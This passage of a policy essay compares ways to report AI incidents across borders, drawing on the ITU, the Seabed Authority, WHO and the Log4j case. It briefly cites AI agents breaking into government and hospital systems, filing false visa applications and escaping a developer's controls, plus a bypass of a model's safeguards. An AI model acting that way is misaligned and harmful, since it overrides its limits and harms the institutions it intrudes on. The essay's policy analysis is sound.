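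Affected states have authority over their own territory too. In the same speech, Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms log on from outside the United States. He also encouraged other countries to keep sensitive data under their own control. A government can't do that if nobody tells it that an American company's agent has been inside its systems.

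### Control of security secrets

Secrecy is the strongest of the four objections. A notice may describe an unpatched flaw in software that the home state's agencies use. If the model runs on a classified military network, even the existence of the incident may be secret. The company might not know which details are sensitive, because intelligence services don't tell AI developers which flaws they exploit. Parallel notification doesn't solve this, since the notice has already gone abroad by the time officials read it. Even EU governments cited national security when they opposed a single EU entry point for incident reports.

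Governments can therefore cite secrecy to object to any direct notice, even a confidential one. But this objection applies only to particular details and probably to few incidents, and governments can decide in advance which details are safe to send. Some did something similar with export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology and includes the United States but not China. In 2017 its members agreed that their controls on technology for hacking tools should not cover information exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. They accepted that defenders in other countries need technical details quickly, even though attackers could use the same details.

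Governments could agree on which facts any AI company may send at once and which must wait for clearance. They would probably exempt military systems from reporting. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may do so voluntarily. An AI treaty with the same exemption would miss some of the most dangerous incidents, but governments might not sign one without it.

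### The right to speak for the country

A foreign ministry wants to be the only office that speaks for its country. If a famous American company told another government that its AI agent had broken into that government's defence ministry, the recipients might treat the message as an admission by the United States.

Under international law, a company's emergency report wouldn't bind its home government. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office, but a private company can't. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, didn't commit the US government to anything. A state also isn't normally responsible for what a company does, unless the company was exercising public powers or acting on the state's instructions or under its control.

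In practice, an ambassador may have to answer questions about an incident that nobody at home has mentioned. Sending the home government a copy at the same time would largely solve this problem, and the company could state in a standard sentence in each notice that it speaks only for itself. If the recipient is a rival power, the home government can add its own assurances, for instance through the channel that the United States and China have announced. This objection, too, applies only to notices sent without the home government's knowledge.

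An American official might also invoke the Logan Act of 1799. It forbids citizens to correspond with foreign governments without authority if they aim to influence a dispute with the United States or defeat its policies. A company sending a factual warning would have neither aim, and no court has convicted anyone under the act.

### Fear of outside interference

A government may object less to a notice than to what other states do with it. Once they know about an incident, they can demand compensation, ask for inspections or call for a pause in training. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office led to an inquiry. Kratsios made a more general version of this complaint in India, saying that governments use safety as an excuse to centralise and so increase the danger of "tyrannical control".

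Publishing a report greatly increases this pressure because parliaments, investors and claimants' lawyers get involved. A confidential notice to cyber-defence offices in the affected states creates less of it. The objection therefore applies to publishing reports and to giving the alerting body a right to inspect companies, but hardly to confidential warnings. Governments with this fear would object more to the standard-setting body proposed in the scientists' letter than to an office that only forwards warnings.

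Some of what governments call interference is legitimate. If an American company's AI agent damages a Brazilian hospital, Brazil has good reason to ask who will pay. The US government may want to avoid that question, but Brazil has no reason to accept this as grounds for keeping the incident secret.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In its published statements, the Trump administration mostly rejects international rules and says little about warnings. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the India summit. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained of burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' influence on technical standards. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports.

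One official has described a possible exception. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also said officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on deepfakes and on threats to cybersecurity and physical infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). An alerting body with no power to make rules would fit Helberg's description better than a global regulator would. A treaty requiring American companies to report to the alerting body would be much harder to reconcile with Trump's words.

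China is more open to an international institution in its official documents. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported United Nations discussions on creating one. In its action plan of July 2025, it called for countries to share information about AI threats and develop ways to respond to emergencies. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged international cooperation and said that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

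But the 2023 initiative also insists on respect for national sovereignty, and neither document proposes that companies report abroad on their own. China could support a UN body for AI and still want Chinese companies to send every report through Beijing.

### The American request about Britain's testing institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, usually before their release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners and didn't give the institute access beforehand. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with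 the US government to add others.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed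 the request to Bloomberg the next day.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, less than three weeks after it became public. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had yet responded, according to a Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who announced on 12 October that the institute would be able to test new models before release. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

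It isn't certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, but Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Nobody has published the date of the request, and Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. OpenAI's release of Astra doesn't settle this either, because the institute may have tested that model after the US agencies finished.

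### How a request can work without a law

Some reports called the request a ban, but no public account mentions a statute, a written order or a penalty. Anthropic still had good reason to take the request seriously, because the government had shut down its business with two models less than three months earlier.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

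The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its source code or underlying technology, was not an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the restrictions by the end of the month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

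A company or its customers can at least challenge a formal order in court. An informal request may leave no document to challenge, and a company that expects to need licences or government contracts has little reason to complain in public. Britain knew which model it had not received because Anthropic had announced it, but a similar request could stop an incident report without other states noticing.

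The June order also began with a company's report to its home government. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials. The government acted quickly, as supporters of reporting through home governments would expect. But its order gave foreign customers no technical warning, and they had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the problem might have been.

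The British case is much weaker evidence of how the US government would handle an incident report. Access to a model gives a foreign agency a powerful tool, whereas a short warning mainly helps it protect itself. The testing was also voluntary, and no attack was under way, so a delay of some weeks did no obvious harm. An American official could refuse Britain early access to Mythos 5.1 and still call the British government immediately if the model had broken into a British hospital.

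The administration's most specific statement about incidents favours disclosure. On 9 October, two days before the reversal became public, the Super Intelligence Force said it had told Anthropic to show "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. The demand doesn't exclude foreign victims, but the force hasn't said how it would treat an incident that embarrassed the United States abroad or exposed an intelligence operation.

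### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

China has punished a cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, over a report that reached a foreign organisation before it reached the government. On 24 November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j. Apache's volunteers maintain Log4j, a free program for recording events that developers worldwide had built into their products. The flaw allowed an attacker to take control of a server by getting it to record a certain line of text.

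The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache had released a fix by the following day. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it had learned of the flaw from other cybersecurity organisations on 9 December, 15 days after the email to Apache. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber-threat information. The company responded that it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

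The ministry's stated complaint was that Alibaba Cloud had not promptly reported the flaw to the telecommunications authorities and had not effectively supported the ministry's work on security flaws. This is narrower than the common account, in which Beijing punished the company for warning foreigners. The company would have avoided the complaint about promptness if it had written to Apache and the ministry on the same day.

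The complaint was probably based on rules on software flaws that took effect on 1 September 2021. They require the provider of a network product to report a flaw in it to the ministry within two days. They also require the provider to notify the maker of a faulty component immediately, so the email to Apache was consistent with the rules. The reported text of the suspension didn't cite a particular article. It is debatable whether the two-day duty applied, since Apache made Log4j but Alibaba Cloud used it in its own services.

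A different clause in those rules would be a greater obstacle to an alerting body. It forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's maker. Alibaba Cloud could write to Apache under this exception, but a Chinese company could not send the same details to an international body, even if it sent them to the ministry at the same time. A notice that described an agent's behaviour without revealing the flaw might be lawful, but few company lawyers would want to test that during an emergency.

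The suspension was mild, since it involved no fine and the company kept its customers. But earlier in 2021, another Chinese regulator had fined Alibaba Group 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. A company recently fined that much has reason to treat even a mild penalty as a warning about its next report.

### Consent in advance by treaty

A state that has agreed by treaty to let its companies send warnings can't easily claim that each warning violates its sovereignty. In 1921, Germany refused to let the steamship Wimbledon carry munitions through the Kiel Canal, although it had promised free passage in the Treaty of Versailles. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923. The judges called the right to make treaties "an attribute of State sovereignty" and declined to treat such a promise as a surrender of it.

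States have already consented to this kind of direct reporting for pollution at sea. Under the MARPOL convention, to which China and the United States are both parties, the captain of a ship that spills oil, or is likely to, must report it without delay to the nearest coastal state. A Chinese captain off the coast of Portugal would report to the Portuguese authorities without needing Beijing's permission.

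Most countries that register ships also have a coast, so they benefit from the duty placed on their captains. The exchange would be less even for AI. American companies developed the models involved in most of the incidents disclosed in 2026, so the United States would at first send far more warnings than it received.

The US government could still have reasons to sign. American systems are targets too, and Washington would want to hear quickly if a Chinese developer's agent had filed false visa applications, as Anthropic's model did. The administration also wants other countries to build on American AI, and Kratsios came to India to promote a programme for exporting it. Buyers might trust these products more if Washington had promised not to block warnings about them. American companies might prefer one agreed form to separate national laws like the one Australia is preparing.

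China would learn earlier about failures at American companies and could show that its stated support for international cooperation is sincere. It would first have to add an exception to its rules on unpublished flaws. States without frontier developers have the most to gain and give up little, but their signatures wouldn't bind those developers unless these states also made reporting a condition of doing business in their markets.

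These incentives are probably too weak to persuade the United States to join a treaty soon. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and in 2025 the administration rejected amendments to the World Health Organization's health regulations partly on grounds of sovereignty. A short agreement among allies about cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure looks more realistic, because those are the areas where Helberg saw possible benefits.

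A government that had signed the treaty could still pressure its companies. An official could call a chief executive and ask the company to wait another day before reporting, and the company might agree without telling anyone. A clause forbidding such pressure would help only if somebody could prove the call had taken place.

A duty in national law would make more difference. If the law required the company to notify the alerting body within 24 hours, the official would be asking it to break the law, and its lawyers would have a good reason to refuse. The duty wouldn't help if the company and the government agreed not to classify the event as an incident.

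Governments would also insist on an exception for national security. To stop them from using it to block entire reports, the treaty could limit the exception to particular details and require the company to send the rest of the report and disclose that it had left something out.

Finally, a state can withdraw its consent. The 1986 nuclear convention requires members to give a year's notice before leaving. If an AI treaty had the same rule, a government could not withdraw in time to hide an emergency that had already begun.

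## What companies may do inside treaty bodies

An organisation that received AI warnings under a treaty would still need rules for dealing with companies. Supporters of direct reporting often cite the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, as proof that companies can belong to a UN agency. The ITU has 194 member states and, by its own count in recent years, more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. These organisations help write technical standards, but only governments can bring complaints about interference or unlicensed transmissions. The International Seabed Authority is a closer precedent for emergency notice because it requires mining companies to report serious incidents directly to its secretary-general.

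### Joining the ITU

Under Article 2 of its Constitution, the ITU is an intergovernmental organisation made up of states and Sector Members, the category most companies join. It has three sectors, for radio, technical standards and development. According to the ITU, a Sector Member can take part in all of its sector's work, while an Associate can join only one study group, a committee of specialists that drafts standards and advice.

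A company normally needs its government's approval to join the ITU. Under Article 19 of the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union*, the government approves the application and forwards it to the secretary-general. Governments can also let their companies apply directly, and the ITU publishes a list of those that do. Even then, the secretary-general asks the government whether it approves. If the government hasn't objected within four months, it gets a reminder, and after four more months of silence the ITU treats the application as approved. A company whose government objects has to take the matter up with that government. A government can avoid this correspondence by authorising the secretary-general in advance to approve its companies' applications. It can also end a company's membership, effective six months later.

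An American AI developer could therefore join only if the US government approved or stayed silent. If an alerting body accepted reports only from members, a government could block a company from reporting before any emergency happened. But an organisation can also accept warnings from companies that aren't members.

The ITU gives states and companies very different rights:

| Activity | Member state | Company as Sector Member | Company as Associate |
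|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions for a study group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working on technical recommendations | Yes | Yes | In one study group, with no part in its decisions |
| Voting | Yes | No | No |
| Attending a world radio conference | As a delegation | As an observer, if it belongs to the radio sector | No |
| Amending the Constitution or Convention | Yes | No | No |
| Registering frequencies and bringing interference complaints | Yes | No | No |

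According to an ITU resolution, the right to vote in all its meetings is "strictly limited to Member States". Companies still have influence because study groups usually work by consensus and company employees often attend conferences as part of their country's delegation. A government can also authorise a company that is a Sector Member to act on its behalf.

Study groups can approve some recommendations without formally consulting governments. They must consult them if a recommendation has policy or regulatory implications, as one on tariffs or numbering plans would, or if there is any doubt about its scope. An AI study group could therefore agree on a technical format for incident notices, but governments would decide which companies had to send them and by when.

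In 2007 the ITU adopted the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for public warnings in which authorities state how urgent, severe and certain a danger is and which area it threatens. A similar format for AI incidents would be useful whichever reporting route governments chose, since a home government could forward a report as easily as a company could send it directly.

### Who can complain about interference

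Companies have a much smaller role under the Radio Regulations, a binding ITU treaty, than they do in the study groups. A company that wants to operate a satellite asks its national administration, usually the telecommunications regulator, to notify the ITU of the frequencies the satellite will use. The administration then deals with other countries' objections. Once the ITU records the frequencies in its international register, other states must take them into account when they approve new stations.

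Complaints also go through governments. If somebody jams a satellite, its operator is usually the first to notice and has the best measurements. The operator tells its administration, which contacts the administration responsible for the source and can ask the ITU for help. In 2024, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden reported satellite interference that the operators Eutelsat and SES attributed to Russia, according to Space Intel Report. An ITU record from 2025 describes a similar exchange among governments over interference between broadcasters in Italy and neighbouring countries.

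Operators can also settle a case directly with each other if their administrations agree. This is often quicker, but it works only if both operators want to solve the problem, so it wouldn't have helped the four European governments if the jamming was deliberate.

### Iran's complaint about Starlink

In March 2023, the Radio Regulations Board, whose elected experts handle disputes under the Radio Regulations, considered a complaint from Iran about Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service. Iran had never licensed the service, but people had brought terminals into the country illegally and were using them under subscriptions with foreign addresses. The regulations forbid private companies to operate a transmitter without a licence from the government concerned. An ITU resolution also requires the state that notified a satellite system to limit its terminals to authorised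 ones as far as practicable.

ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, a record of ten Board meetings, covers the next three years. Norway had notified the Starlink frequencies at issue, and the filings listed the United States as an associated administration. The Board therefore addressed its requests to those two governments, not to SpaceX. The ITU's staff wrote to Norway on 1 June 2023, and Norway hadn't replied by the next meeting. On 27 October, the Board asked both governments to act immediately to disable the terminals in Iran (de Selding, *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*).

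SpaceX disabled the terminals Iran identified, but Iran said it couldn't find every terminal. Norway passed on the operator's claim that checking each terminal's location wasn't feasible. The Board doubted this because users in Iran saw a warning message in English and Persian, which suggested the system could detect their location. The Board later noted that Starlink had found and disabled more than 2,500 illegally operated terminals in one area.

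Some of the Board's evidence came from satellite operators, which had described in an ITU working party how their systems could switch off unauthorised terminals. Companies' participation in technical work thus helped the Board judge what was possible, but the Board had to ask Norway why SpaceX hadn't switched off such terminals in Iran.

At its first meeting of 2026, the Board noted that the dispute had continued since March 2023 "without any progress". Norway hadn't responded to the latest complaint, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board found that Norway was breaking the rules but concluded that it had no authority to suspend the satellites' frequency assignments. It again urged both governments to have SpaceX disable the terminals and decided to raise the problem at the 2027 world radio conference.

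Another difficulty was determining which government should answer for the company. Iran had trouble corresponding with both Norway and the United States, and the Board concluded in 2025 that an associated administration has no obligations under the Radio Regulations. By 2026 the United States had notified frequencies for satellites that support Starlink, so the Board addressed the United States too. AI companies with subsidiaries in several countries could cause the same confusion.

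The Starlink case shows how little an international body can do if it can address only governments. Norway could leave the Board's letters unanswered, and SpaceX never had to explain itself to the Board. The case is a poor guide to how quickly governments would pass on a warning about an AI attack, though. Norway and the United States had political reasons not to help, because Starlink gives Iranians a way around state censorship, and nobody was asking them to stop an emergency.

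The ITU's treaties contain one rule that resembles direct emergency notice. Under its Constitution, radio stations must give absolute priority to distress calls, whoever sends them, and a ship in distress may call for help on any radio equipment it has, without any government's permission. But the call goes to nearby ships and rescue services, not to the ITU. The rule is therefore a precedent for a developer warning a threatened hospital directly, but not for one reporting to an alerting body.

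### Mining companies report to the Seabed Authority

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may explore for metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction only if a member state sponsors it and it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority.

Regulation 33 of the International Seabed Authority's rules on nodule exploration covers emergencies. A contractor whose activities have caused or threaten serious harm to the marine environment "shall promptly report to the Secretary-General in writing" by the most effective means. The secretary-general "shall notify in writing the contractor and the sponsoring State" and must immediately report the incident to the Authority's other members. The regional and global organisations concerned also receive a copy.

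This is almost the reverse of the nuclear notification convention, under which states send the notices and operators have no role. The sponsoring state can't review or delay the contractor's report, though the state soon learns of it. The state's own law may also require the contractor to report at home, in which case the contractor would notify both the state and the international body.

The standard contract repeats the duty and says what a report must contain:

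- the coordinates of the area affected or likely to be affected
- what the contractor is doing to prevent, contain and repair the harm
- how it is monitoring the effects
- any further information that the secretary-general reasonably requires.

Before starting work, a contractor must also submit a contingency plan that includes arrangements for notifying the secretary-general immediately, warning nearby ships and holding regular exercises. An AI developer with a similar plan would know whom to call in an emergency and what to tell them.

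The same procedure applies if the secretary-general "otherwise becomes aware" of an incident, so he or she doesn't have to rely on the contractor. A coastal state that fears damage to its own waters can write to the secretary-general with its reasons, and the contractor and its sponsor can then examine the evidence. An AI body could let affected states report their concerns in a similar way.

The secretary-general can also take temporary measures for up to 90 days. The Authority's Council of 36 member states can order the company to change or suspend its work. If the company doesn't comply promptly, the Council can act at the company's expense. An alerting body wouldn't need these powers to pass on a warning. Governments that accept such powers over a handful of ships in the Pacific would be much less willing to let an international official shut down a data centre.

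### Why a mining company accepts these duties

Companies accept these terms because an exploration contract with the Authority gives them the exclusive right to explore for nodules in their area for 15 years. In exchange, they agree to treat the contract's terms as enforceable, accept the Authority's control and admit its inspectors. A company can lose its contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations.

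States have agreed to this arrangement in advance by joining the convention and by sponsoring particular companies. A state can withdraw its sponsorship, usually with six months' notice, and the company loses its contract if it can't find another sponsor by then. This power gives the state influence over the company, but the state can't use it to stop a report that is due today.

It is harder to tell how well the duty works in an emergency. "Promptly" isn't a fixed deadline, and there appear to be no public figures on how quickly contractors have reported environmental damage. One well-documented use of Regulation 33 was a response to a protest. In November 2023, Greenpeace activists boarded a ship that Nauru Ocean Resources Inc (NORI) was using for exploration. The secretary-general called on them to leave the ship and on others to stay at least 500 metres away, according to the International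 Seabed Authority.

A Dutch court refused NORI's request for an order to keep the activists 500 metres away. The judge described the secretary-general's call as "not an enforceable measure", according to Greenpeace International, which was a party to the case. NORI had accepted the Authority's control in its contract, but Greenpeace had no such contract. An AI body that relied on contracts could likewise oblige participating developers to report, but not an independent laboratory running a test or a criminal gang using a stolen model.

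### The Metals Company's American route

A company can also stop depending on the Authority if a government offers it permission to mine on other terms. NORI belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also owns Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd (TOML). Both subsidiaries have contracts with the Authority to explore in the Pacific. In April 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). That month, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for a permit under a 1980 US law.

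The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, so it doesn't accept that companies need the International Seabed Authority's permission. In January 2026, NOAA merged its separate reviews for exploration and commercial mining into one, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). TMC USA then filed a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its first, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*. Antsygina's legal analysis, *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, notes that the American application areas overlap substantially with those that NORI and TOML hold from the Authority.

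The Authority responded through the two subsidiaries it had contracts with, NORI and TOML. In July 2025, its Council asked for more information from contractors at risk of breaking their obligations. In March 2026, the Authority's legal and technical experts singled out NORI and TOML, asking whether they had helped, directly or indirectly, to appropriate seabed resources outside the UN system and whether they had shared contract data outside it.

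NORI sued in June, complaining that the Authority hadn't told it the legal basis for the inquiry or treated it fairly. TOML sued after NORI. The case went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The chamber didn't grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry, and it has yet to decide the case itself.

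Two days later, the Council extended NORI's contract by five years. Greenpeace International said this risked showing that companies can use aggressive lawsuits to avoid consequences. Antsygina is more cautious, pointing out that the inquiry had made no finding against NORI when the Council approved the extension, and that the Authority can still suspend or terminate the contract. She considers the lawsuit both a genuine defence of contractors' rights and a source of leverage for the company. The company fought to keep the contract, so the Authority's threat to withdraw it clearly still matters to the company.

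As of early December 2026, The Metals Company has no US permit for commercial mining. NOAA has certified a separate application for exploration, and conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application. Certification is a finding that the company has the necessary money, technology and plans. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) says the permit would come later. The company expects to have it before commissioning its offshore collection system, which it aims to do in the last quarter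 of 2027.

If the American subsidiary starts mining, it will have no contract with the Authority and so no contractual duty to report an accident to the secretary-general. It will answer to NOAA, and the US government will decide what to tell other countries. The company would in effect have switched from reporting directly to reporting through a home government, in much the same part of the ocean. NORI's contract would still require it to report incidents from its own work.

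The lawsuit also shows how differently the two organisations treat companies. NORI could sue the Authority in its own name because the two had a contract, whereas governments made the submissions in the Starlink dispute. An AI body that could punish companies for failing to report would have to give them similar rights to know the case against them and reply. Those procedures would slow down the punishment without necessarily delaying the warning.

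### What an AI body could withhold

The Seabed Authority can impose duties directly on companies because it can withhold a contract they want. International recognition of radio frequencies is valuable too, but the ITU gives it to states, and the Board can't suspend it when a government ignores the rules on unauthorised terminals. An organisation that only convenes companies, as the OECD does with its questionnaire on AI risks, has even less to withhold. It can ask companies to report emergencies, but only national law could compel them to.

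AI developers don't need an international permit to train or sell their models. States could require companies to hold a certificate from the alerting body before selling frontier models in their markets, and the body could withdraw the certificate from a company that hid an emergency. The United States might object as strongly as it does to the Seabed Authority's control of mining, but it would find it harder to help its companies avoid the requirement. It can issue permits to mine parts of the Pacific floor because no other country controls them, but it can't give OpenAI the right to sell in Brazil or India. It would have to put pressure on those countries, for example by threatening them with tariffs or the loss of American models. Small states might give in, so a certificate would work best if the EU or several large countries required it together.

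Without new trade rules, the alerting body could also encourage reporting by sending early technical warnings only to companies that promise to report their own incidents, and cutting off those that break the promise. Developers and cloud providers would want to know how an agent escaped from a competitor's controls, because the same method may work on theirs. This would be a weaker incentive than the threat of losing a market. A developer that hides incidents also probably needs the warnings most, and cutting it off would leave its customers less safe too.

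## How WHO uses reports that do not come from governments

An AI alerting body that has no benefits to withhold from companies that fail to report could still learn about emergencies from other people. The World Health Organization (WHO) has collected such warnings since the 1990s. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report serious outbreaks to WHO, but WHO may also follow up reports from doctors, journalists, charities and other states. The government has the first duty to report and a chance to reply before WHO acts, but it doesn't control what information reaches WHO. The arrangement is therefore somewhere between reporting through home governments and reporting directly to an international body.

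### WHO's rumour-checking before SARS

Under the older regulations, in force from 1971, governments had to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. WHO was supposed to wait for an official notice before responding to a suspected outbreak, according to Heymann and Rodier (2001) in *Hot Spots in a Wired World*. Governments often kept quiet because reporting an outbreak could hurt trade and tourism. India lost about $2 billion in trade and tourism after a plague outbreak in 1994, partly because of exaggerated media coverage.

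WHO began revising the regulations in 1995 and started looking for sources other than governments long before it finished the revision. In 1997 it set up a team to check rumours of outbreaks. That year it also worked with Canada's health ministry to develop the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which searches news reports and online discussion groups for signs of disease.

*Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team worked. It picked out reports that might matter internationally and sent them to WHO's regional offices, which asked the health authorities of the country concerned. The team could also ask organisations working there, such as the Red Cross. WHO sent a confidential weekly list, which included reports it was still checking, to about 800 subscribers, among them national health authorities and UN agencies.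 It put only officially confirmed outbreaks on its public website. An AI alerting body could make the same distinction, since technicians can use an unconfirmed warning that would only alarm the public.

WHO's legal basis for using such reports was doubtful. *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, a 2003 law article, argues that the old regulations authorised WHO to use only information from member states. The World Health Assembly, where those states make WHO's decisions, had supported the use of other sources in a May 2001 resolution, but the regulations hadn't changed.

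### What SARS changed

The first known patient with SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) fell ill in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002. GPHIN detected reports of an unusual respiratory illness there as early as 27 November, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December.

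*Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004) recounts China's detailed and reassuring reply of 12 December. Laboratories had identified all but one of 23 influenza viruses as the common type B, and the number of cases was normal for the season. This may all have been true, but epidemiologists later concluded that Guangdong had probably had two outbreaks that November, one of influenza and one of SARS. China's reply addressed the reports WHO had received, which described influenza. A government can therefore answer a request for verification promptly and honestly and still not mention the emergency.

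On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease in Guangdong that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The next day, the Chinese health ministry officially reported 300 cases and 5 deaths. The email's death toll was far too high, but the outbreak was real. The email may not have prompted the ministry's report, because Guangdong's government had already told Beijing about the outbreak on 8 February, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*.

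The official report came 87 days after the first known patient fell ill, and it didn't end the delays. The ministry told WHO that the outbreak was coming under control, and China obstructed the entry of WHO's assessment teams. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 29 days after the official report. By then, its partners were already investigating patients in Vietnam and Hong Kong. When WHO declared the outbreak contained in July, there had been 8,098 probable cases of SARS and 774 deaths, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*.

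In a May 2003 resolution, WHO's member states asked its director-general to take account of reports other than official notifications and to check them. They also asked the director-general to alert other countries to serious threats when necessary, "after informing the government concerned". The resolution did not require WHO to obtain that government's consent. WHO had used unofficial reports before SARS, but the outbreak helped persuade governments to write the practice into binding rules.

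### The current rules, step by step

The new regulations, which governments adopted in 2005, took effect in June 2007. Member states amended them in 2024, and WHO lists the amended version as current since 19 September 2025. The text below follows WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

Article 6 requires each state to assess events on its territory with a questionnaire that asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours through its national focal point. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not the event, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak can notify WHO late and still meet the deadline. An annex limits this problem by requiring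 states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. An AI reporting rule would have the same weakness if its deadline ran from a company's "determination" that an incident had occurred.

Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from other sources, but it must assess them by established epidemiological principles and then inform the government of the country where the event is said to be happening. Before acting on a report, WHO must consult that government and try to get it to verify the report. Because WHO only has to try, the government can't block action simply by refusing to confirm the report.

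Article 9 also requires states to tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, about a health risk abroad that they have discovered through imported or exported cases, goods or disease-carrying animals. If travellers arrive in Thailand with an illness they caught elsewhere, the Thai government must report it even if the government of the country where they caught it does not. An equivalent rule for AI would require affected states to report intrusions that seem to come from a foreign company's agent.

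WHO normally tells the government who sent a report. It may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified", a phrase the regulations don't define. A hospital doctor whose government might arrest her would seem to have a good case for confidentiality, but WHO decides, and she can't be sure of its decision before she sends the report.

Under Article 10, the government must reply to WHO's request, or at least acknowledge it, within 24 hours, and must supply the public health information it has by the same deadline. The regulations define verification as information from the state that confirms the status of an event on its territory, so the government under suspicion does the verifying. WHO has no right to send inspectors without that government's agreement.

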